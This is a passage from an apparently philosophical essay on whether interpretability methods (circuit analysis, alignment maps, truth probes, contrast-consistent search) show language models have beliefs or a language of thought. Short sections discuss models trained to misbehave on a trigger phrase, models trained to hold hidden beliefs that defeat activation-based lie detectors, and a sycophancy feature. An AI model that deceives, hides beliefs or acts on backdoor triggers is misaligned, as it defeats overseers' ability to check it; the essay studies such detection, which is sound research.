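Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether large language models use similar circuits. *A Implies B* (2024) extends circuit analysis to propositional logic in such models. These models' training on ordinary text makes it harder to isolate a general rule, because the word "rain" has associations that a node labelled 9 does not. A useful test would be to choose premises whose logical conclusion the model's associations make unlikely, and check whether the same components still carry out the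 step.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a careful circuit analysis may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

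There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

Another is to check the two acceptable cases separately:

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

The answers are always the same, but the intermediate conclusions differ. We therefore need to know which formula is right to say which propositions the network represents on the way to its answer.

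The researchers tried both common ways of identifying the algorithm a network uses. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that still gave every correct answer when all other parts were removed, then for logical operations that matched the units in each circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each candidate.

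The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but the improvement levelled off after four operations.

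These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks so. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation isn't false just because it involves one more unit than its rival.

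If one successful explanation of a network's behaviour contains the step "A and B" and another doesn't, their success can't establish that the network represents "A and B". This matters for the language of thought hypothesis, which is a claim about what the network's representations and processes are like. An engineer who only wants to predict or change the network's behaviour can use any explanation that allows this, so for that purpose explanations don't have to be unique.

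The objection is weaker against less specific claims. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps show that the model pairs people with countries in a way that a fixed vector can change, which would hold under many different accounts of the circuit that reads the pairing. Brinkmann and colleagues' account is more vulnerable to the objection because it assigns a particular step to each layer. Their swaps rule out many alternatives, but nobody has counted how many remain.

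### When any algorithm can be matched

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to particular units. Researchers who study larger networks usually allow a step to be spread over many units. They look for an alignment map, a function that turns an activation into a list of numbers in which each step of the algorithm has its own entries. They then replace one step's entries with their values from another input, convert the list back into an activation, and let the network continue. If the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would, they count this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

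The alignment map is usually linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test is almost uninformative. Under fairly weak assumptions, if a network and an algorithm solve the same task, some alignment map matches them perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different activations, that for each possible answer every layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

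The rough reason is that each input has its own activation, so an unrestricted map can work like a codebook that lists the algorithm's intermediate results for each one. After researchers replace one of these results, the map has to convert the edited list back into an activation, and it can produce one that happens to make the network give the algorithm's answer. In that case the map does the reasoning, and the network only turns a suitable activation into an answer.

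The experiments show that such maps can be found in practice. In one task, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm that first works out the order of the names and then picks one. They matched it perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, by using a powerful nonlinear map. With a linear map, the match was nearly perfect only for a fully trained model.

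The choice of map can also change conclusions about trained networks. In another task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether both pairs matched or neither did, as opposed to only one matching. With linear maps, the algorithm's separate comparisons of the two pairs fitted the early layers well but the third layer much less well. With nonlinear maps, they fitted every layer almost perfectly. Depending only on the map, a researcher could conclude that the network merges the two comparisons by the third layer or that it keeps them separate.

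Sutter and colleagues show that interventions, which many researchers had seen as the solution to the problem of overly flexible probes, solve it only if they are too simple to solve the task themselves.

### Why the encoding has to be assumed

The claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm is informative only if some result could count against it. If researchers can use any alignment map, almost no result could. They can make the claim informative again by restricting the maps, for example to single units or linear functions, but every restriction assumes something about how the network encodes information. Allowing only linear maps assumes that the network encodes the relevant steps linearly. If it doesn't, the test may fail even though the network carries out those steps.

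Othello-GPT illustrates the risk. If an algorithm included the step "this disc is black", which only the nonlinear probes could decode, a linear map would give evidence against the network implementing that algorithm, while a nonlinear map would give evidence for it. The intervention can't show which map is appropriate.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. One reasonable guide is what the network's later layers can compute. If reading an intermediate conclusion takes more computation than the rest of the network can perform, the network can't be using that conclusion, even if a map can extract it. This favours simple maps, but not necessarily linear ones, since the later layers are nonlinear.

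Some interventions on bound facts meet a demanding standard. To swap two people's tags, Feng and Steinhardt added the same vector whatever the names and countries were. This vector can't contain a codebook, because it doesn't depend on the input. The method relies on the strong assumption that tags and words combine by addition, but the experiment could have failed if that assumption had been false.

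Researchers can assume a linear encoding without assuming a language of thought, because directions could encode a map, a set of probabilities or a single unstructured fact. The sentence-like structure comes from the algorithm or notation that researchers choose to test, and the encoding assumption determines whether the test can show that they chose wrongly.

Testing maps on new inputs might provide a further constraint. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a known set of inputs, but not that researchers could learn it from a sample or that a learned map would work on other inputs. The maps for random networks did work on new examples of the same task, so testing on similar sentences is not enough. Learning a map from some names and sentence patterns and testing it on others would be more informative, because a map that captures a general mechanism in the network should still work,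 while one that relies on its own codebook should not.

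## Whether reading beliefs from activations requires sentences inside

A network may represent the proposition that Alice lives in Laos without believing it. The network could be supposing that she does to answer a hypothetical question, or aiming to make it true. Philosophers call belief, supposition, intention and desire propositional attitudes because each is directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition, as when a farmer hopes that it will rain and a bride fears that it will. Belief also comes in degrees, called credences. Someone who puts the chance of rain at one in four has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain.

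Saying that a network believes something means identifying a proposition and claiming that the network has a particular attitude to it. Researchers who read beliefs from activations are committed to a language of thought if beliefs are sentences in the head, but that is only one theory of belief, and their methods may not depend on it.

### A log of a network's thoughts

Chalmers (2025) proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. He argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because it matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has started or has a war as its goal.

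Chalmers's central challenge is thought logging, which means building a system that takes the computational facts about a network and lists its attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Ideally it would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it. Chalmers admits that no broad and reliable techniques for this exist yet.

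A log of a network's attitudes could never be complete. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which people hold even while asleep. He suggests that a network has its occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. Anyone who believes p arguably also has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q, so the full list would be infinite. A practical log would have to cover only occurrent attitudes, or only the most important attitudes.

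Chalmers thinks current methods each supply part of what a log needs. Probes can decode whole propositions, and edits like those to Othello-GPT strengthen the case that the network uses them. But researchers have to choose every proposition in advance and know whether it is true, which is easy for a board game but hard for most of what people discuss with chatbots. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals without already knowing the network's goals. Propositional probes partly remove the need to choose every proposition in advance, because they combine names and attributes decoded separately, though only from fixed lists.

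Sparse autoencoders produce a long list of entries, called a dictionary, without anyone choosing them. Most entries seem to stand for single concepts, not propositions, and some may not stand for concepts at all. One entry in Anthropic's dictionary is active when the model is being sycophantic, but people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so the entry may track a habit rather than a thought. Chalmers allows that a few entries may stand for whole propositions, but rules out a separate entry for every proposition. He suggests combining dictionaries with a method for finding which concepts the network has bound together.

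He also considers experiments that edit a fact in a network's weights. After one such edit, a language model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly to Rome to see it, which looks like a change of belief. But when researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would presumably make the connection in both directions.

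Chalmers explicitly says that propositional interpretability does not require a language of thought. He counts map-like states as attitudes in a generalised sense, and thinks that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. The sentences in the log are the researcher's descriptions of these states.

However, his suggestions for improving the methods rely on structure. It would be much easier to log propositions nobody anticipated if the network built its representations by binding reusable parts together. Such structure would help with thought logging, but a network without it could still have attitudes to log.

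### A sentence in the head or a pattern in behaviour

Fodor holds that to believe it is raining is to have an inner sentence that means "it is raining" and works as a belief. For example, the sentence might combine with a desire to stay dry and cause the person to take an umbrella. Goldstein and Levinstein place him in a broader tradition, representationalism, which holds that a belief is an internal state that represents a proposition and has the right effects, whether or not that state is a sentence.

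Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended a different view, interpretationism, which holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain what it does. On this view, its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. The system's internal workings are not directly relevant.

We can compare the two views using an example from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. A language model reads a story in which a key is in a chest, and a probe on its activations labels the proposition contains(chest, key) as true.

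If beliefs are inner sentences, this result is encouraging but far from sufficient. The researchers supplied the proposition, so they would still have to find parts of the activations that stand for the key, the chest and containment, and show that the same parts recur when the key is in a drawer or the chest contains a coat. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, the researchers should instead check whether the model says that the key is in the chest, tells a character who is locked out to open the chest, and infers that the key is lost when the chest sinks. The probe would then matter only as evidence of what produces these answers, and it would be strong evidence if editing the decoded state changed all of them together.

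The views also differ on how to interpret a conflict between the probe and the model's behaviour. Suppose the probe indicates the chest, but the model keeps sending people to the drawer. A representationalist can say that the model believes the key is in the chest and is lying, provided that the decoded state has the effects of a belief elsewhere. An interpretationist would look for a goal that would explain a lie, such as keeping people away from the chest. If nothing else the model does fits such a goal, it is simpler to say that the model believes the key is in the drawer. Using probes to detect lies therefore fits representationalism better, but it requires only an inner state that works as a belief, whether or not that state has parts.

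Language models' answers depend heavily on how a question is worded, which is a problem for both views. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to the models. A state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another hardly works as a belief, and unstable behaviour is hard to explain with a single set of goals. One possible response is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs.

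### When several logs fit the same network

A chess program moves its queen and loses the game. It may have wanted to win and wrongly believed the move was good, or wanted to lose and known the move was bad. More games would probably settle this, but Quine and Davidson argued that some choices between such interpretations remain open however much evidence we collect. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, applies this argument to thought logging, which aims to record an AI system's beliefs and desires. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit a network equally well, there is no unique log to recover, and the log's contents depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that defenders of thought logging must either give up interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

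Chalmers has a partial answer, because he doesn't limit the evidence to behaviour. He follows David Lewis, who wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them, which for a network include every weight and activation. Finding a state that tracked how good a move is for the program's own side could help us decide between the two explanations of the lost game. But the abstract's argument covers internal organisation as well as behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues found thousands of equally good interpretations of networks with only a handful of units. Inner sentences wouldn't remove the problem either. There would be a fact about which sentences the network contained, but we would still have to work out what their parts meant.

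Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Such a model may be deceiving people strategically, or the phrase may trigger something closer to a reflex. Smith and Chughtai warn that, in the worst case, there may be no fact about which of these kinds of description is correct for current language models.

Another objection is that a correct log can leave out something important. Suppose two networks both answer "yes" when asked whether Paris is in France or Spain. One has stored only that Paris is in France, and answers using a general procedure for "or". The other has stored the whole disjunction as a single item. Both have the same dispositional belief, so their logs have the same entry. But if we edit both networks to place Paris in Italy, the first should change its answer to "no", while the second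 may still answer "yes" because its stored disjunction is intact.

Chalmers could reply that a record of mechanisms would show the difference. This seems right, but then only the record of mechanisms, not the list of beliefs, predicts what the networks will do after the edit. The difference also matters for the language of thought, because a procedure that handles any two propositions joined by "or" is structure-sensitive processing, unlike a stored answer. Two networks could therefore have identical lists of beliefs even if only one of them had anything like a language of thought.

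### When a decodable state is a representation

We can ask whether a state represents anything before asking whether it is a belief. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for representation and ways to test them. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property.

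In the story about the key, a successful probe supports the information condition. If editing the decoded state changes the model's answers as predicted, that supports the use condition. To test for misrepresentation, we could look for a confusingly worded story in which the key is in the drawer but the activations indicate the chest, and the model answers "the chest" as a result. The choice of edit matters because, according to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that one common technique for erasing information from activations can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from other content that tends to accompany it.

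The third condition, the possibility of error, is the most controversial. Harding argues for it on the grounds that representation should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success in a particular task, so accuracy and success are too loosely linked to support the condition. Chalmers also accepts information and use as guides to what a state represents, but treats the possibility of error as a requirement on theories of representation. For beliefs, the condition seems hard to give up, since a lie detector is of little use if it can't tell a lie from an honest mistake.

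None of these conditions requires the state to have parts. A single number could carry information about where the key is, guide the model's answers and sometimes be wrong. Williams and colleagues describe two lines of research. One asks which contents a model represents, for example whether it represents facts about the world or only patterns among words. The other asks what the vehicles are, meaning the internal states that carry those contents. It includes the question of how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for whole facts, which Williams and colleagues regard as open. A probe that satisfies Harding's conditions helps identify contents, but the language of thought hypothesis is mainly a claim about vehicles.

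Williams and colleagues describe a proposal on which the requirements for belief come in degrees, so a state can be more or less belief-like.

### How truth probes work

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a truth probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed. They gave LLaMA-30B thousands of statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and recorded the last word's activation in a late layer, since the activations of earlier words can't reflect how a sentence ends. They then used the statements' true-or-false labels to train a small network with three hidden layers to score each activation between 0 and 1.

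Each test used a topic left out of the probe's training. With activations from the model's last layer, the probe's accuracy ranged from 72 percent for both animals and companies to 97 percent for capitals. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of ten probes and the statements about capitals overlapped with those about cities.

The labels in this method record what is true, not what the network believes. Suppose a network believes the myth that goldfish forget everything within seconds. A probe for belief should give that statement a high score, but training would penalise it for doing so. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, acknowledge that their truth probes probably detect a mixture of facts and widely accepted beliefs.

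To test probes on belief itself, researchers need models whose beliefs they know. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, and verified these from the models' written reasoning and from whether the beliefs carried over to new tasks. This test is close to an interpretationist standard for belief. Activation-based detectors did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many detectors also fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

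### Making two probabilities add up to one

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using labels. They looked for a direction in the activations consistent with the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method starts from a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The researchers record the activation for each version. They then subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", because otherwise the probe could just detect which of the two words is there. A linear probe converts what remains into a probability that the version is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

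$$L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is 0 when at least one of them is 0, so it rewards confident answers.

| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
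| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss needs the confidence term because a probe that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent, and it needs the consistency term because a probe that always answers 0 has no confidence penalty. The top two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers about cats. The method therefore sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is true, and Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate.

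The method works only if there is some direction in the activations along which a high value for a statement goes with a low value for its negation. No part of the activations has to stand for "not", because a network could meet this condition with a single number for how well each statement fits the facts. Burns and colleagues note that the method can use any two mutually exclusive answers, and for reviews they used "Positive" and "Negative".

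Many things other than belief satisfy the condition. If most people would accept a statement, most people would reject its negation, so a direction for popular opinion would have a low loss too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related criticism that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference may not be between true and false.

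Over five models and ten datasets, the method's average accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When misleading examples in the prompt reduced one model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, the method's accuracy did not fall. This suggests that the method found something other than what the model was about to say, though not necessarily a belief.

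### What happens when a statement contains "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's probe had no consistency condition, so Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether it handled negation correctly. They turned statements like "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes on the last layer classified 83 percent of the ordinary scientific statements correctly but only 41 percent of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing because roughly half of the negated statements were true.

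A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same answer, so it would be right about only about 17 percent of the negated statements. The actual accuracy was between that and chance, so "not" evidently changed the output but didn't reliably reverse it. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53 and 60 percent, depending on the layer. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in simple statements, rather than truth itself.

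Bao and colleagues suspected that the failure came from the network rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, using eight Llama models of different sizes. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes failed on all six topics in the two weakest models and succeeded on all six in the most capable one, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58 even on affirmative statements, compared with 1.0 after the model was trained, so the probes alone did not produce the result.

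So the failures on negation were probably partly due to weaker models. But Bao and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar for attributing a belief. They also did not test whether the models use the direction.

Probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model could produce this result without applying the two words correctly. Suppose the activation only encodes how many of the two parts are true. True "and" statements then score 2 and false ones score 0 or 1, while true "or" statements score 1 or 2 and false ones score 0. Within each set, every true statement scores higher than every false one, even though the count doesn't depend on which word joins the parts. A better test would join one true and one false statement with each word in turn, because the count is 1 in both cases but only the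 "or" statement is true.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on the altered statements instead of reusing old ones. Their nonlinear probe separated true from false negated statements as well as it separated ordinary ones, and they attribute the earlier failure to the trained probe rather than to the model's representations. However, a network that ignored "not" would also pass this test. It would still have different activations for "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" and "The sun doesn't orbit the earth", and a probe trained only on negated statements could learn the reversed labels. Showing that the network takes "not" into account requires a single probe that works on both ordinary and negated statements, as in Bao and colleagues' experiment.

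Even a probe that passed this stricter test perfectly would not have found a symbol for "not". The text already contains the word, and the activation might record only the outcome, just as a calculator can display the answer to a subtraction without displaying a minus sign. Testing whether the network has a general operation for negation would require intervening on the steps between the text and the activation.

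Haller and colleagues' other results are harder to reconcile with belief. They added typos, changed the word order (as in "Much to learn, you still have"), and translated statements into French and Spanish. Across ten models, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as the wording became less like ordinary text. The effect was just as strong for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Translation sharply reduced separability, even though the translated statements were not measurably less predictable to the model.

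Haller and colleagues retrained the probes each time, so a probe that had learned only one style can't explain these failures. The information may still be there in a form their probes couldn't detect, and smaller models may understand French less well. But someone who believes that the earth orbits the sun has the same belief whatever language they read it in, since a proposition is what a sentence and its translation have in common. If a network separates truth from falsehood only in familiar wording, the probe may be detecting a response to particular English sentences. Fodor's inner code was supposed to be independent of English, so this would be evidence against a language of thought as well as against belief.

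## Arguments that meaning depends on the context of use

The same words can express different propositions on different occasions. This is a potential problem for probes, because the label a probe assigns, such as "green", stays the same for every text. If the meaning of a representation depends on its context, the label may fit the probe's training texts but not others, even if the probe detects the same information in both.

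Philosophers have described several ways that meaning can depend on context, with very different consequences for a language of thought. A thought can be about different things depending on who has it and when, why something is being described, or what the thinker's surroundings contain. What a thought leads to also depends on the thinker's other beliefs, and some philosophers think a thought gets its meaning from what it leads to.

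### A rule for "I" and "now"

If Alice and Bob both say "I am hungry", Alice may be right and Bob wrong. But "I" isn't ambiguous in the way "bank" is. English speakers know a single rule for it, which is that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. David Kaplan, in *Demonstratives* (written in 1977), called such a rule the word's character, and called what the word contributes on a particular occasion its content. The character of a whole sentence is a function from contexts to propositions. For "I am hungry", it takes a context $c$ and returns

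$$\text{the speaker of } c \text{ is hungry at the time of } c$$

If Alice speaks at noon on Monday, the result is the proposition that Alice is hungry at noon on Monday.

Kaplan also wrote a formal logic for indexicals, which are words like "I", "here" and "now", so a formal language can contain them. In this logic, "I am here now" is true in every context, but what Alice says with it isn't a necessary truth, since she could have been elsewhere. A machine can infer "I am tired" from "I am hungry and I am tired" without identifying the speaker, as long as the context stays the same. It will make mistakes if it stores "it is noon now" and reuses the sentence at three o'clock.

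John Perry argued in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) that thought, like language, needs indexicals such as "I". He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he thought "I am making a mess". The thought "John Perry is making a mess" wouldn't explain why he stopped, because if he had forgotten his name, he could have believed that and kept walking.

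Context-dependent meaning fits well with a language of thought. Two shoppers who each think "I am making a mess" believe different propositions, since each is thinking about themselves, but both will check their trolleys. If they have the same inner sentence, that would explain why they behave alike.

A probe labelled "Alice is hungry" might work on stories that Alice narrates and fail when Bob is the narrator. A probe labelled "the narrator is hungry" could work on both, and the researcher would only have to look up who the narrator is. Relabelling Othello discs as "mine" and "theirs" was a similar solution. Indexicals therefore don't prevent researchers from using fixed labels, as long as the labels describe character rather than content.

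### Painted leaves

Charles Travis argued that many ordinary words depend on context in a way that no such rule captures. In an example from his essay *Pragmatics* (1997), Pia paints the reddish-brown leaves of her Japanese maple green. Admiring her work, she says that the leaves are green, and this is true. Then a botanist phones, looking for green leaves to study their chemistry. If Pia tells the botanist that her leaves are green, she says something false. Between the two remarks, the purpose of the description changes, but the leaves and the meaning of "green" do not. Travis calls this dependence on context occasion-sensitivity.

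One response is that "green" is a hidden indexical. Zoltán Szabó proposed that colour words have an unspoken slot for the part of the object that must have the colour. Pia would then be talking about the surface of the leaves in the first remark and what lies beneath it in the second. "Green" would then have a rule like the one for "I", but longer.

Travis denies that anyone could state such a rule in advance. Even if we know that Pia means the surface, we can ask whether it is green when half the paint has flaked off, or when it looks green only under a coloured lamp. A further slot might settle each case, but there could always be another case that the existing slots don't settle. The dispute is hard to resolve because a long enough list of slots can handle any examples critics have already thought of.

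To see how this affects a probe, suppose an activation contains three quantities, each of which is 1 or −1. Let $s$ be 1 if the leaves look green, $n$ be 1 if they are naturally green, and $c$ be 1 if the conversation is about decoration and −1 if it is about chemistry. A linear probe for "green", in the sense relevant to the conversation, needs a sum $as + bn + dc + e$ that is positive when the leaves count as green and negative when they don't. Now take Pia's maple and a naturally green plant that someone has painted brown:

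| Leaves | Conversation | Do they count as green? | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted green | Decoration | Yes | $a - b + d + e > 0$ |
| Painted green | Chemistry | No | $a - b - d + e < 0$ |
| Painted brown | Decoration | No | $-a + b + d + e < 0$ |
| Painted brown | Chemistry | Yes | $-a + b - d + e > 0$ |

Adding the two "yes" rows gives $2e > 0$, and adding the two "no" rows gives $2e < 0$. These contradict each other, so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly from these quantities, as with the label "black" in Othello. A probe could succeed only if the network had already computed which sense of "green" was relevant and encoded the answer separately.

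The researcher could instead train one probe for "looks green" and another for "naturally green". This is much like relabelling "Alice" as "the narrator", but if Travis is right, the new labels will also be occasion-sensitive. Even if both probes are accurate on every text in the test set, their labels might not fit a new kind of conversation.

### Explicit thoughts behind inexplicit sentences

Fodor agreed that a sentence's words and their arrangement often don't determine its meaning, but he thought this was true of language and not of thought. In a 2001 article, he argued that sentences usually leave out part of what the speaker is thinking. For instance, someone who declines toast by saying "I've had breakfast" means that they have had breakfast today, although the sentence doesn't mention today. Hearers can fill in what is missing. But a thought has no hearer, so Fodor concluded that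 its content must be fully explicit. He also believed that either language or thought had to be compositional to explain productivity and systematicity, and he concluded that thought must be, because language wasn't.

This is in some tension with his earlier arguments, which relied on people's ability to understand new sentences. If the meanings of sentences don't come from their parts, that ability is weaker evidence that thoughts are built from parts. The earlier arguments could still hold if language is compositional enough to reveal a pattern in thought, even if it isn't strictly compositional.

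Travis would object that thoughts are no more explicit than sentences. In *Unshadowed Thought* (2000), he extended his view from language to thought. When Pia thinks that her leaves are green, she may not have settled whether half-flaked paint would count. She can have the thought without anyone interpreting it, but this doesn't show that the thought determines an answer for every possible case. Fodor's argument is about words that speakers leave out, and it doesn't show that the concepts themselves are free of occasion-sensitivity.

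### Rain in the garden and rain on a mountain

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor used a different kind of context-dependence to argue that his own theory explains only part of the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the thought that it's raining. During a dry spell, this thought might lead someone to think that the garden needs the rain, but on a mountain hike, it might lead them to think about turning around. In a language of thought, "it's raining" is the same inner sentence both times, and computation responds only to the syntax of such sentences, so it seems mysterious that the effects differ.

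Letting the syntax vary with the context doesn't solve this problem. *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) explains that if the sentence expressing a thought changed form whenever the thinker's other beliefs and plans changed, we could no longer say what difference that same thought makes to different plans.

Fodor's main example was the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which greatly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. He defined the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines how much it complicates any theory or plan we add it to. He argued that if simplicity depended only on the belief's syntax, the belief would have to complicate every theory or plan by the same amount, which it doesn't.

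Ludwig and Schneider reply that the same contribution can have different results. Adding a gram to the Moon hardly affects its size, but adding a gram to a star on the verge of collapse could change its size enormously. Fodor had made this distinction in another case. Adding "John loves Mary" to a text always adds three words, but it makes the total word count odd in some texts and even in others. He denied that complexity works the same way. But as Ludwig and Schneider point out, his definition describes a property that the belief has regardless of what we add it to, so his argument is self-defeating.

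They also consider a repaired version, which assumes that beliefs and plans are simple or complex in the same sense, and that complexity therefore adds up. As a counterexample, they measure a shape's complexity by its number of sides. Adding a square to an L-shape can fill in the corner and reduce its sides from six to four, while adding the same square to another shape can increase the number of sides.

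The reply also works for the rain example. Let $R$ stand for "it's raining". The gardener also believes "if $R$, the garden gets water", and the hiker believes "if $R$, the path is dangerous". The rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" depends only on form, and $R$ has the same form in both cases, but the conclusions differ because the other premises differ.

A thinker must still find the right premises, and almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other. In Ludwig and Schneider's example, a cold day might remind someone of Beethoven's Ninth because it was cold when they first heard it. A computer that checked every stored belief before each decision would be far too slow. Ludwig and Schneider regard this as an unsolved empirical problem, but not as proof that thinking can't be computation. Schneider's *The Central System as a Computational Engine* sketches a solution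 that draws on global workspace theory, the theory that specialised processes in the brain share selected information by broadcasting it widely.

If the effects of a thought vary in this way, a probe labelled "it's raining" can still be right in both contexts, but researchers may misinterpret interventions that use it. Suppose they add the probe's direction to an activation and expect the model to recommend turning back. In a text about gardening, the model may instead recommend leaving the hose in the shed. The direction would still mean "it's raining", but the rain would have different consequences, so researchers should consider the rest of the text when they predict the effect.

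### Meaning as use

Inferentialists think that expressions have their meanings because of the inferences people make with them. So far we have assumed the reverse, that the meaning of "it's raining", together with other beliefs, determines what follows from it. Inferentialism owes much to Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use, and Robert Brandom developed the theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994).

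According to Brandom, understanding "apple" includes knowing that we may infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple." Brandom follows Wilfrid Sellars in calling this a material inference, one that is good because of what the words mean, without an added premise. A logician would say that the inference has an unstated premise, that all apples are fruits, and is valid because of its form once we add that premise. On Brandom's view, logical words such as "if" let speakers state which inferences they already accept, so formal inference depends on material inference.

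Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that language models fit this view because they learn to draw inferences from text, without anyone programming logical rules into them. But how models learn doesn't show what they have learned. The network that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths in trees also learned only from examples, yet it learned an operation it could apply to different nodes.

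Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a problem for inferentialism in 1991 concerning compositionality. Someone might infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" but not from "brown" or "cow" alone. The inferential role of "brown cow" would then include a step that doesn't come from the roles of its parts. Fodor and Lepore argued that if meanings are compositional but inferential roles aren't, meanings can't be inferential roles.

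An inferentialist could try to count only the inferences that hold because of what the words mean, such as the one from "brown cow" to "cow". But this requires a clear line between truths about meaning ("all bachelors are unmarried") and truths about the world ("brown cows are dangerous"), and Quine argued in 1951 that there is no such line.

Arai and Tsugawa answer Fodor and Lepore with Quine's argument. They say that Fodor and Lepore's objection relies on a distinction between meaning and facts about the world, because it assumes that the danger of brown cows is only a fact about the world. They add that a language model cannot draw this distinction, since it learns both kinds of sentence from text in the same way. But without the distinction, "dangerous" counts as part of the meaning of "brown cow", so the original problem remains.

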